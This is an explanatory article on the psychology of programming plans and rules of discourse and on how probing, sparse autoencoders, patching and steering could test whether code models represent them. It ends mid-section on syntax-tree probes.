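# Internal representations of programming plans and conventions in code-generating models

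## What are programming plans and rules of discourse?

Programming plans are stock solutions that experienced programmers recognise and reuse, such as a loop that adds up numbers as a user types them in. Rules of discourse are the conventions programmers follow when they combine these solutions. Psychologists in the 1980s proposed that experts know both, as well as the syntax of a programming language. Language models now write programs too, and the question is whether their internal states contain anything similar.

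A code model is a language model trained on source code, whether it specializes in code or is a general model that also writes programs. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a name or a bracket. It writes by computing a probability for every possible next token, adding one token to the text and repeating. Each computation runs through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model has a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, which the next layer updates. If a model carries information about what a loop is for, and not just how it is written, that information must be in the hidden states. Researchers look for it with small classifiers, called probes, and other tools. They take their description of what to look for from research on people.

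### Plans and how they combine

Soloway and Ehrlich's *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984) is the usual starting point. It defined plans as generic program fragments that represent stereotypic sequences of action. The word "plan" is slightly misleading because it suggests an intention, often a new one, whereas a programming plan is a routine the programmer already knows. Davies, in *Knowledge restructuring and the development of expertise in computer programming* (1992), thought "script" was a better word, borrowing the psychologists' term for what a person knows about a familiar course of events, such as a meal in a restaurant. Language model researchers use "planning" in a different sense, to mean that a hidden state carries information about text the model has not yet written, and "lookahead" is a safer name for this.

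The idea grew out of research on memory. In *Learning to Program = Learning to Construct Mechanisms and Explanations*, Soloway (1986) described Chase and Simon's classic experiment, in which chess masters recalled more pieces than novices from a meaningful position but no more than novices when the pieces were placed randomly. One interpretation is that masters store positions in meaningful chunks. Détienne's 1990 review, *Expert Programming Knowledge*, reports a similar pattern in programmers: experts remember a program better than novices do when its lines are in order, but lose this advantage when the lines are shuffled. It was harder to establish what the chunks contain. Soloway and Ehrlich remarked in *Tacit Programming Knowledge* (1982) that experts are often unaware of this knowledge, so asking them about it would reveal little.

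Soloway's group at Yale therefore wrote down a theory of the chunks and tested it indirectly. They described each plan as a frame, a format from artificial intelligence in which a packet of knowledge has named slots and each slot takes a value. Two of the simplest frames describe the jobs a variable can do. In Python notation they look like this:

| Slot | Counter variable | Running-total variable |
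|---|---|---|
| Purpose | counts occurrences of an action | builds up a sum one step at a time |
| Starting value | `count = 0` | `total = 0` |
| Update | `count = count + 1` | `total = total + num` |
| Context | a loop | a loop |

Both updates are assignment statements in the language's grammar, but programmers seem to tell them apart by function. In *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983) compared variables to actors, who take different roles in a play.

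Besides these variable plans, the theory includes control-flow plans, which regulate how other plans produce and use their values. One is the running-total loop, which initializes its variables, then repeatedly reads a number and adds it to the total until a stopping condition holds. Its three variants test the total, the counter or the number just read. A special input that stops the loop, such as 99999, is called a sentinel. Another control-flow plan is the skip guard, a test that skips a computation when the data would make it fail, such as checking that `count` is greater than zero before dividing by it.

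Programmers use plans to achieve goals, and most of the skill lies in combining the plans. Soloway's standard example is a program that reads whole numbers, stops at 99999 and prints the average of the rest. The goals are to read the numbers, sum them, count them, divide and print. Summing and counting each have their own loop plan, but the program reads each number only once, so the programmer has to merge the two loops into one. The guarded division comes after the merged loop, an arrangement Soloway called abutment. The Yale group found from thousands of student programs that students have particular trouble with merging. Merging also scatters the lines of a plan. For example, the counter is initialized near the top of the program and updated inside the loop, with lines from other plans in between.

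Programmers do not necessarily write these lines in their final order. In Robert Rist's theory, which Davies reviewed, each plan has a focal line that directly encodes its goal. For a counter, this is the line that adds one. The programmer starts with that line and works outward to the starting value and the rest of the plan. A code model that writes from the first token to the last must produce the starting value before the update that makes it necessary.

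The theory of plans describes programmers' knowledge, and not just common snippets, because it ties code to purpose. Soloway compared the averaging problem with one that looks unrelated, in which a program reads a series of letters until a "#" appears, then prints "F" if any of them was an "F" and "T" otherwise. The plan structure is nearly the same, with a flag in place of the running total, and an expert can see this and carry the solution over. Jain, Demirtaş and Cunningham (2025), in *PLAID*, interviewed ten instructors who had compiled lists of plans for courses or research, and concluded that finding common code patterns is not enough to produce plans that serve teaching. By the same reasoning, if a code model reproduces a frequent string of tokens, that does not show that it represents a plan.

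### Rules of discourse

Two programs can do the same job but differ greatly in how easy they are to read. Soloway and Ehrlich attributed much of this difference to rules of discourse, which they compared to the conventions of conversation. Five rules matter for their experiments.

- A variable's name should reflect its function. One test program breaks this rule by keeping the alphabetically last letter it has read in a variable called `LeastLetter`.
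- A program should contain no code that cannot be of use. In their 1982 paper Soloway and Ehrlich treated this as a principle of tacit communication: a test for negative numbers informs the reader that negative numbers may turn up.
- A variable that gets its starting value by assignment should also get its later values by assignment. If the program is going to read the value from the user anyway, setting it to zero first is superfluous.
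- Code should not do double duty "in a non-obvious way", as the wording that Détienne reproduces has it.
- `IF` belongs where the body will run only once, and `WHILE` where it may need to run repeatedly. A program that caps a convict's sentence at 99 with a `WHILE` breaks the rule, because one pass always suffices.

A program that breaks these five rules still runs, and in most of the test materials it computed the same values as the conventional version. Soloway and colleagues called the conventional version plan-like and the other unplan-like. They made programs less plan-like either by building them from less typical plans or by modifying typical plans in unusual ways, usually so that one piece of code did two jobs.

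The averaging problem shows the second recipe at work. Here is a plan-like solution in Python, where `int(input())` reads a whole number from the user and `break` leaves the loop:

```python
total = 0
count = 0
while True:
    num = int(input())
    if num == 99999:
        break
    total = total + num
    count = count + 1
if count > 0:
    print(total / count)
```

And here is an unplan-like solution to the same problem:

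```python
total = -99999
count = -1
while True:
    num = int(input())
    total = total + num
    count = count + 1
    if num == 99999:
        break
if count > 0:
    print(total / count)
```

The second program tests for the sentinel too late, after the loop has added 99999 to the total and counted it as an input. The starting values of −99999 for the total and −1 for the count cancel these errors. If the user types 4, 6 and 99999, the total goes from −99999 to −99995, then −99989, then 10, while the count goes from −1 to 0, then 1, then 2. The program prints 5.0, as the first one does. But the starting values now do double duty, since they both initialize the variables and correct the loop's errors, and a reader can't see the second purpose from those lines alone.

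### The experiments

If experts use plans to understand programs, they should find it easy to fill a gap in a program when the surrounding code follows the conventions, and hard when it does not. Soloway's group tested this with a method borrowed from research on stories, where readers use their knowledge of scripts to supply missing events. The researchers removed one line from a short Pascal program and asked programmers to write the line that best completed it, without telling them what the program was for.

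An early test in the 1982 paper created a conflict between two expectations. The program prints ten square roots and lacks the line that gives the variable `N` its value. The line after the gap makes `N` positive if it is negative. A reader who assumes that the program contains only necessary code will infer that `N` can be negative, and so that the missing line reads it from the user. A second version adds a line before the loop that sets `N` to zero, which suggests that the missing line is an assignment instead. Significantly fewer novices chose to read the value in when the conflicting line was present (chi-squared 5.20, p < 0.05). More experienced programmers chose to read it in about as often in both versions. They were faster than the novices when there was no conflict, but significantly slower when there was one. Soloway and Ehrlich interpreted the delay as evidence that only the experienced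 group had noticed the conflict.

The 1983 study used the averaging program, in Pascal versions close to the two above, with the counter's starting value left blank. Its "advanced" subjects only needed to have reached the end of a second semester of programming. Of the 47 who saw the plan-like version, 37 gave the correct line, which sets the counter to 0. Of the 44 who saw the unplan-like version, 3 gave the correct −1. (One sentence in the printed paper swaps the names of the two programs, but the table is correct and its counts yield the reported chi-squared of 47.7.) Correct answers took an average of 2.26 minutes for the plan-like program and 3.98 for the other, though only three people contributed to the second figure. Soloway and colleagues also noted that, by standard measures of complexity such as the number of lines, the unplan-like program should have been easier, because it is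 shorter and has less nesting.

The large gap between 37 and 3 does not by itself establish that plans are responsible, because the unplan-like program is also a harder puzzle. To fill the blank correctly, a reader has to notice that the loop counts the sentinel and then work out how to compensate, which would take effort even from someone with no expectations. Without a group of novices, the study could not separate the two explanations.

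In the first of the two 1984 studies, novices and advanced programmers filled in the missing lines of several programs, some plan-like and some not. The advanced programmers, whom the literature usually calls experts, answered correctly 61% of the time and the novices 48%. Plan-likeness affected accuracy, and its effect depended on expertise. The experts did significantly better than the novices on plan-like programs but, as Davies recounts, dropped to the novices' level on unplan-like ones. Difficulty alone does not readily explain this pattern, since experts should also do better than novices on hard puzzles. The experts' mistakes are further evidence against that explanation, because on unplan-like programs they tended to supply the line that would have been correct in the plan-like version, as the theory had predicted.

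The second 1984 study tested memory, and only experts took part. Soloway and Ehrlich showed them each program three times and had them write down as much of it as they could, word for word. On the second and third showings, the experts could add to or correct their earlier attempt. The plan-like and unplan-like versions differed only in a couple of critical lines. People who recall the members of a category usually begin with the most typical ones, so if experts store programs as plans, they should recall the critical lines of plan-like programs early. The experts did recall more critical lines from plan-like programs than from unplan-like ones, and recalled them on earlier trials.

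Further support came from PROUST, a system built by Soloway's colleague Lewis Johnson, which used a library of plans and of typical departures from them to find bugs in students' programs. Davies reports that it fully analysed 167 of 206 student solutions to one problem and correctly recognised 562 of the 598 bugs in those 167. This is good evidence that plans describe programs well, but weaker evidence about how programmers think. Similarly, code model output that parses neatly into plans would be weaker evidence about the model's internal representations than about the code it writes.

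### Beacons, and reading by expectation

The psychologist Ruven Brooks used the term "beacons" for surface details in code that typically indicate a particular structure or operation. An informative variable name can be a beacon, and so can the few lines that swap two values, which suggest a sort. To study how readers use such cues to infer plans, Détienne showed experienced programmers a Pascal program one instruction at a time and asked them what they learned from each new line and what they expected next. When they saw the declaration of an integer named `I`, they inferred a counter and expected a loop later in the program. When they saw a line that set `I` to 1, they expected another that would add 1 to it. After seeing a counter and a certain form of `WHILE` loop, they inferred a linear search, which goes through a list item by item. Détienne extracted 269 such inferences from the transcripts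 and grouped them under 47 general rules.

Such strong expectations can lead programmers to make mistakes. In an earlier experiment by Détienne, experts debugging another person's program missed errors at places where they strongly expected a particular value, because they did not check that the value was there. Programmers also misremember code in ways that fit their expectations. Those who had read a counter named `J` recalled it as `I`, and one recalled a `REPEAT` loop as the more usual `WHILE`. These slips are perhaps the best evidence that plans are mental structures, since the programmers remembered lines that were not on the page.

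Beacons also make code models harder to study. A human reader uses the name `count` as a clue to a variable's role and can use other clues when the name is missing. A classifier that detects "counter" in a model's hidden states may be detecting the role or only the name. Researchers can't tell which from ordinary code, because the two nearly always occur together.

### How far the theory holds for people

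Programmers may not understand a program's plans first when they read it. Pennington (1986), in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, distinguished several kinds of relation in a program's text: the goals it serves, how data passes between operations, the order in which statements execute, and the conditions that trigger each action. Plans belong with goals and data flow. Yet when Pennington tested 80 professional programmers on short programs, their mental representations seemed to follow the order of execution. They answered questions about control flow faster and more accurately than questions about data flow or function. They also recognised a statement faster just after seeing one from the same control structure than just after seeing one with the same function.

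In a second study, 40 professionals read and then modified longer programs. They too began with the order of execution, but after the modification task they understood function and data flow better, apparently with some loss in their understanding of control flow. Détienne replied that the two accounts are compatible, since knowledge of loops and branches can also take the form of schemas, and that a good model of the expert would specify which knowledge is used in which situation. That seems right, but it means giving up the claim that plans are the natural unit of expert reading. It also means that representations of loops and branches in a code model's hidden states would not, on their own, be evidence of plans.

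David Gilmore and Thomas Green raised a different doubt: whether plans are independent of programming language. Soloway held that they are, since an expert can carry out the same template in Pascal, C or PL/I, but nearly all the supporting experiments had used Pascal. Gilmore and Green coloured the lines of programs to show which belonged to the same plan, then asked programmers to find bugs. The colours significantly helped Pascal programmers but did not help Basic programmers. Gilmore and Green explained the difference by arguing that Pascal's notation makes it easier to see what each statement is for, a property they called role-expressiveness. If so, plans may be partly a product of the notation in which people learn to program.

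Training also affects whether programmers use plans, which the theory did not predict. Gilmore and Green compared programming with chess, where attack and defence are inherent in the game and masters learn them however they are taught. If plans were inherent in programming problems, skilled programmers should likewise learn them however they are taught. But in Davies's experiments, the ability to pick plans out of a program depended largely on whether the programmer had experience of software design, which he thought helps people connect the structure of a problem with the structure of the code. A defender of plans can answer that knowledge of them may need both a readable notation and good teaching to develop, and still be real. But plans would then be something that some skilled programmers have and use, in some languages, rather than a universal mark of expertise.

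Davies argued that plan theorists explain expertise by the possession of plans and then use plans as the only measure of expertise, and that Soloway and Ehrlich had no independent measure of how good their experts were. This is a little harsh, since the 1983 study, for one, selected its programmers by semesters of training, which has nothing to do with plans. But semesters are a poor guide to skill, and Davies's data supported his broader point. Intermediate programmers in his experiments appeared to have the same range of plans as experts and noticed violations of them just as reliably, but took much longer. He concluded that late in the growth of skill, how programmers organise and use their plans changes more than how many they have.

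The people and programs in these studies also limit what one can conclude from them. Sim, Morris and colleagues (2006), in *An Initial Study to Develop an Empirical Test for Software Engineering Expertise*, reviewed research on programming expertise and found that the experts were often senior students or teachers of introductory courses. The programs were typically about 100 lines long, and sometimes only 10 or 12. Their length matters because programmers seem to rely less on plans as programs grow. When Rist asked people to group lines that "did the same thing", experts grouped almost entirely by plan, but they did so less when the programs were complex.

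Even in short programs, experts both recognize plans and run the code in their heads. In a study by Détienne and Soloway, experts talked aloud while filling in missing lines. They worked through the code with actual numbers to check for unforeseen interactions between plans, in both plan-like and unplan-like programs. They did this especially with programs that compute an average, apparently because they had learned from experience that a counter inside a loop tends to interfere with the code around it.

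## How can one test whether a model represents a plan?

Soloway's group had to infer what programmers knew from the lines they filled in. Researchers who study code models can record any hidden state while the model reads or writes a program, or change one mid-run before the model continues. But a hidden state consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody can recognize a running-total loop just by looking at them. Researchers need tools for finding the plan, and they need to decide beforehand what would count as finding it.

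There are four things to show, in rising order of strength:

1. A classifier can tell from hidden states alone whether a program contains the plan.
2. The classifier still works when the variables have different names, when the loop has a different wording, and when the program is in another language.
3. Changing what the classifier reads changes the code that the model writes, in the way that a different plan would.
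4. The representation has slots, like the frames in Soloway's theory. It should be possible to exchange the counter and the total, or to change the stop value from 99999 to −1, and leave the rest of the plan alone.

A model could meet the first condition just by tracking variable names. A model that stored fixed snippets, with a switch for choosing among them, could pass every test except the one for slots.

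### Probes and their controls

The simplest reading tool is the linear probe. It takes the hidden state $h$ for one token at one layer and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a function $\sigma$ that turns it into a probability. Researchers fit the weights $w$ on labelled examples without altering the model, then measure the probe's accuracy on examples it has not seen. The weight vector has as many entries as the hidden state, so researchers can also use the trained weights as a direction to add to the hidden state or remove from it.

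High probe accuracy can mislead because the probe is itself trained. If a hidden state preserves everything about the input, a powerful enough probe can learn any task from it, whether or not the model does anything similar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes checking for this with a control task. In the control task for parts of speech, each word in the vocabulary is randomly assigned one of 45 tags and keeps it in every sentence. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent these tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorising each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

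On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task of predicting random tags. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored about the same on parts of speech, at 97.3%, but 92.8% on the random tags. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its accuracy was much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. This is one reason most researchers now prefer linear probes.

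Selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently from accuracy. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second but less selective, and Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that probes on recent models identified the input token very accurately from the earliest layers. Their accuracy then fell, before partly rising again in later layers. This matters for plans because the name `total` is a beacon, and a probe can easily read it from the hidden states.

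Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe on random tags. Other checks had shown that the probe was good at not learning the task itself, but it still scored 74.48%. The paper's explanation is that the random tags depend only on the word's identity, which the hidden state already contains. Low selectivity is therefore ambiguous, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as a sign that one cannot tell what the probe has used.

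It is better to design a control that tests for a specific shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would make another run succeed when copied into it. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for another (AUC measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Studies of coding agents shuffle labels for the same reason.

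### A test for the running-total loop

The following test is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. It checks whether a model's hidden states distinguish programs with a running-total loop from programs without one.

The probe reads the hidden state at the line break after the loop. In most code models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the state at this point can reflect the whole loop. The line break is also the same token in every program, so the probe can't use that token's identity to tell the programs apart.

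Suppose the researcher collects 1,000 programs from the web, half of them with a running-total loop. Of the 500 with the loop, 450 use the name `total` for the sum, and 25 of the 500 without it also have a variable with that name. A probe that detects only the name `total` will correctly classify 450 programs in the first group and 475 in the second, an accuracy of 92.5%. If most of the programs without a running total have no loop at all, a probe that detects the token `while` could do just as well.

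The remedy is to write programs in matched pairs. Here is one member of a pair:

```python
total = 0
while True:
    num = int(input())
    if num == 99999:
        break
    total = total + num
print(total)
```

In the other program, the update line is `total = num + num`, so the program overwrites `total` on every pass and prints twice the last number before the stop value. The two programs differ in a single word and have the same length, keywords and operators, but only one keeps a running total.

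The researcher then varies the name and the loop independently of the plan. The variable can be `total`, a neutral `x` or a misleading `largest`. The `while` loop can become `for num in iter(lambda: int(input()), 99999):`, a Python idiom that keeps reading numbers until it gets 99999. The two shortcuts now give wrong answers:

| Update line | Loop | Running total? | Answer from the name `total` | Answer from the token `while` |
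|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total = total + num` | `while` | yes | yes | yes |
| `x = x + num` | `while` | yes | no | yes |
| `total = num + num` | `while` | no | yes | yes |
| `total = total + num` | `for` | yes | yes | no |
| `x = num + num` | `for` | no | no | no |

If every combination is equally common, each shortcut scores 50%. A subtler shortcut remains, because every running total so far has the same name on both sides of the equals sign. The researcher can block it by adding counters such as `total = total + 1` to the negative examples and by splitting some of the running totals over two lines (`new = total + num`, then `total = new`). The counters also test whether the probe can separate counting from summing, which Soloway's theory treats as different plans. If it can't, it has found something broader than either plan.

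The probe trains only on Python programs with `while` loops and one list of names. The researcher holds out several sets of programs and reports the accuracy on each:

- programs with new names, some of them misleading
- programs with `for` loops
- translations into C and Pascal
- programs for other purposes, such as adding up fines or rainfall

Both members of a pair must go on the same side of the train-test split, so that the probe can't succeed by matching near copies. Averaging over the held-out sets would hide which kinds of change the probe fails on. A probe that works with new names but fails on Pascal is detecting something specific to Python. That could still be a kind of plan knowledge, since Gilmore and Green's results suggest that people's plans may also depend on the language.

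The test also needs two controls. One is to give each variable name a random label, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task, which shows how much the probe could achieve by memorising names. The other is to train an ordinary classifier on counts of the words in each program. If this classifier beats chance, word counts still help predict the plan, and the probe's score is little evidence that the model represents it.

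### Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens

A probe can only find what a researcher already has labels for. A sparse autoencoder looks for structure without labels, by learning to rebuild hidden states from a large set of directions while using only a few of them at a time. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard version. An encoder turns the hidden state $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, and a decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat{h}$:

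$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, called a feature, and each entry of $f$ gives the strength of one feature on the current token. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

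The first part penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the sum of all feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Other versions keep only the $K$ strongest features, or set each feature to zero when it falls below its own threshold. He and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 features on a small Qwen3 model, and aimed for 80 or 160 active features per token.

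To apply this to the running total, a researcher would run the matched programs through the model and look for features that are active in one member of a pair and inactive in the other. The researcher would usually then collect the texts on which a feature is most active and describe what they have in common. That description can be accurate for those texts but still be a poor guide to when the feature is active in general.

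Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this problem in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by having a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a feature, then counting how often the feature was active on them. Of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, only 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts. But the study probably left out the features that matter most here. The researchers showed the model short snippets, with ten tokens on either side of the activating one, and dropped features that were no longer reliably active on these snippets. A running-total loop is longer than that, so a feature that depended on the whole loop would probably have been dropped.

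Average sensitivity also fell as the autoencoders got larger. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, doesn't activate whenever a more specific one, such as one for algebra, does. Similarly, a feature for running totals might not activate on loops with a stop value because a narrower feature activates instead. A researcher who looked only at the general feature would then wrongly conclude that the model didn't represent the plan. A single plan may also be split across several features, perhaps one for each language.

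A probe may be a better tool than an autoencoder for detecting a concept known in advance. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) reviewed two large evaluations. In one, which covered 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on autoencoder features did no better than those trained directly on the hidden states. In the other, four simpler methods beat an autoencoder at detecting 500 concepts. Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are worth using to discover concepts nobody has specified. For code, researchers could use them to study how a model divides up programs and whether its divisions match Soloway's, instead of starting from his list.

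The logit lens offers a quick way to see what a direction does. At the end of a run, the model multiplies the last hidden state by a table called the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same table to a hidden state from an earlier layer, or to a direction $d$ found by a probe or an autoencoder:

$$\text{scores} = \text{norm}(d)\, W_U$$

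Here "norm" is the rescaling the model normally applies just before this step. The direction favours the tokens with the highest scores. If a supposed running-total direction mostly favours `total`, `Total` and `totals`, the researcher has good reason to suspect it represents a name.

However, many directions favour no recognisable group of tokens. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found that 24% of features in one Gemma 2 model and 26% in a larger one favoured a coherent set of tokens. These figures depend on the chosen thresholds, but coherent features were more common near the start and end of the model than in the middle. A direction that helps organise several lines of code might well be in the middle and favour no particular token, so an unreadable result from the logit lens is not evidence against a plan.

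Newer tools are meant to work better in those layers. The Jacobian lens estimates a hidden state's average effect on later computation across many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that more reliably reveals the intermediate results in a model's reasoning.

### From reading to use

Even a probe that passes every test above might read something that the model never uses. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes of models that process nested brackets could read the depth of nesting, the distance between brackets and which open bracket had to close next. Blocking the model's access to that open bracket ruined its performance, but removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect. A readable property may also make up very little of a hidden state. *Beyond Decodability* (2026)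 reports that a probe could identify the speaker from the top layers of a speech-recognition model, although the speaker's identity contributed very little to a reconstruction of those layers from known properties.

To find out what a model uses, researchers intervene. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt and save its hidden states. Then they run it on a second prompt, replace the hidden state at a chosen layer and token with the saved one, and see how the output changes. For the running total, the first prompt could begin with a comment asking for the sum of the numbers and the second with a comment asking for the largest. The same unfinished program follows both, with a neutral variable `x`, and stops just before the update line. Let $m$ measure how strongly the model favours a line that adds over a line that compares. The effect of the patch is

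$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{largest}}}{m_{\text{sum}} - m_{\text{largest}}}$$

If $m$ is 4 after the request for a sum, −4 after the request for the largest number, and 2 when the researcher patches the second run, then $R$ is 6/8, or 0.75. This means the patch has moved the model three quarters of the way from the plan for finding the largest number to the plan for computing a sum.

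The choice of where to patch matters. The final hidden state of the last token determines the next token by itself, so copying it will always give an $R$ of 1 and reveal nothing about plans. A patch at an earlier layer or token is more informative, especially if it changes several lines in a coordinated way. If the patch comes before any code, for example, the starting value should change along with the update line, because a running total starts at 0 but a search for the largest number usually starts from the first number. (Showing lookahead takes a two-part test of its own.)

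Steering changes the hidden state without a second run. The researcher adds a direction $v$ to it:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The direction $v$ can be a probe's weights, a feature, or the average hidden state for running-total programs minus the average for their matched partners. The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly $v$ is added. If $v$ represents the plan, adding it should make the model write an accumulating loop where it otherwise would not.

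Steering has no effect if $\alpha$ is too small, and if it is too large the model may write nonsense, which differs from the original output but is not evidence of a plan. The researcher therefore has to check that the output is still sound, and to compare $v$ with random directions of the same length. The measure of success should also exclude nonsense. When He and colleagues steered models towards refusing requests, they counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", a test that a garbled response could pass. Code allows a stricter check, because the researcher can run the program and see whether it prints the sum.

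Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used interventions to compare what a probe reads with what a model uses. Their probe detected whether a statement was true. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder once by how closely each matched the probe's direction and once by how much a small change in it affected the model's answer. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's true-or-false answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The output was always a valid answer. When they ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap was smaller, with 12% flipped by the shared features and 8.5% by the probe-only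 features, so the probe-only features had some effect. Even so, a probe's direction is a poor guide to which features the model relies on.

Removing a direction is a common intervention, and its results are easy to misread. If $\hat{w}$ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, the researcher computes

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

and looks at whether the model gets worse. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, showed that this usually leaves the information in place. A new probe, trained on the edited hidden states, recovered the original accuracy in every case Jiang checked. A hidden state that stores the same fact in two places shows how this can happen. A probe may use only one of the copies, and deleting that copy disables the probe but not the model, if the model uses the other.

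Jiang's remedy is to keep training probes and removing their directions until no linear probe does better than chance. Removing all those directions reduced the accuracy of two small pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, whereas removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Under the usual method, the same representations had looked unimportant. This weakens the bracket result for depth and distance, unless a newly trained probe also fails on the edited states. It also complicates a rule proposed in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026), that an accurate probe whose direction has little effect on the output has probably learned a coincidental pattern in the data, because the model may be using another copy of the information.

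Interventions can also give misleading positive results. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which changing part of a hidden state altered the output as if a feature had changed, but through a normally dormant pathway. A convincing case that a model represents a plan would therefore combine several interventions, showing that the model writes the expected code when researchers insert the representation and can no longer do so when they remove it completely.

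### Testing for slots

The averaging problem from Soloway's experiments is well suited to a test for slots, because it needs both a counter and a running total. Suppose a model has read this much of a program:

```python
a = 0
b = 0
while True:
    num = int(input())
    if num == 99999:
        break
    a = a + num
    b = b + 1
```

If a program stores a total in `a` and a count in `b`, a model that represents the averaging plan should check that `b` is greater than zero and print `a / b`. In a partner program the two variables swap roles, so the model should print `b / a`. The researcher looks for the part of the hidden state that records which variable is the counter, and copies it from the model's run on the partner program into its run on the first. If the model then checks `a` and prints `b / a`, the edit has changed which variable fills each role and left the plan intact.

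For this to work, the hidden state has to record more than the presence of a total, a counter, an `a` and a `b`, since all of those are the same in both programs. One way to record the pairing is to give each role its own matrix, which transforms the vector for whichever variable fills the role:

$$h \approx R_{\text{total}}\,v_a + R_{\text{count}}\,v_b$$

Swapping $v_a$ and $v_b$ gives a different result, so the pairing can be recovered. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) studied structures of this kind, which separate roles from their fillers. Its probes could read a sentence's subject, verb and object from a single hidden state, including a language model's hidden state for the final full stop. It also built working probes directly from the role-and-filler description, without the usual training. These results cover grammatical roles and don't establish whether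 the roles of variables in a program work the same way.

A researcher could also try to change the stop value from 99999 to −1 in the hidden state and see whether the model writes `if num == -1`. This is a weaker test than exchanging the counter and total, because a model can copy a number from the instructions into the code without representing what a stop value is for. To distinguish the counter from the total, the model has to infer from the loop what each variable does.

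### How complete an explanation to expect

These tests check only whether a model has and uses one kind of knowledge, and don't fully explain how it writes code. Some researchers who once sought full explanations of models now have less ambitious goals. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, but found this difficult and now favours work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

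Lindsey's team has found it easier to translate hidden states into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the hidden state from the description. Such a description could suggest that a model represents a running total, but it would still need testing by the methods above, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions.

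In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that a network's individual neurons are mostly understandable as they are, without a sparse autoencoder. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of neurons in a random sample of 500 from GPT-2 XL, an early language model, have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such readings can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron might do something quite different in combination with others. The same could be true of a direction that seems to represent a running total.

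## Do models represent the parts that plans are built from?

A running-total loop depends on several simpler facts about a program. The update line has to sit inside the loop, and the `total` in that line has to be the same variable initialised above the loop. Both `total` and `num` have to hold numbers, and the value of `total` has to change on each pass. A model whose hidden states did not encode all of these facts could hardly represent the plan that combines them. Researchers have looked for representations of each fact, mostly one at a time.

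### Syntax

A syntax tree shows which pieces of a line belong together. In `total = total + num`, the sum on the right forms one branch, and the assignment joins that branch to the variable on the left. In *AST-Probe*, Hernández López, Sánchez Cuadrado and colleagues (2022) asked whether a probe could rebuild the whole tree from a model's hidden states.

A probe outputs numbers, so they first turned each tree into numbers. They split every branching point until it had only two branches, then recorded how high up the branches of each pair of neighbouring tokens meet. For the line above, the heights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Cutting the line at the largest number separates `total` from `= total + num`, and repeating the cut on the remainder recovers the tree. Two further lists hold the labels, such as "assignment". The probe learns a matrix $B$ that maps hidden states into a smaller space, where the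 squared distance between neighbouring tokens should put the pairs in the same order as their heights:

$$\hat{d}_i = \lVert B h_{i-1} - B h_i \rVert^2$$

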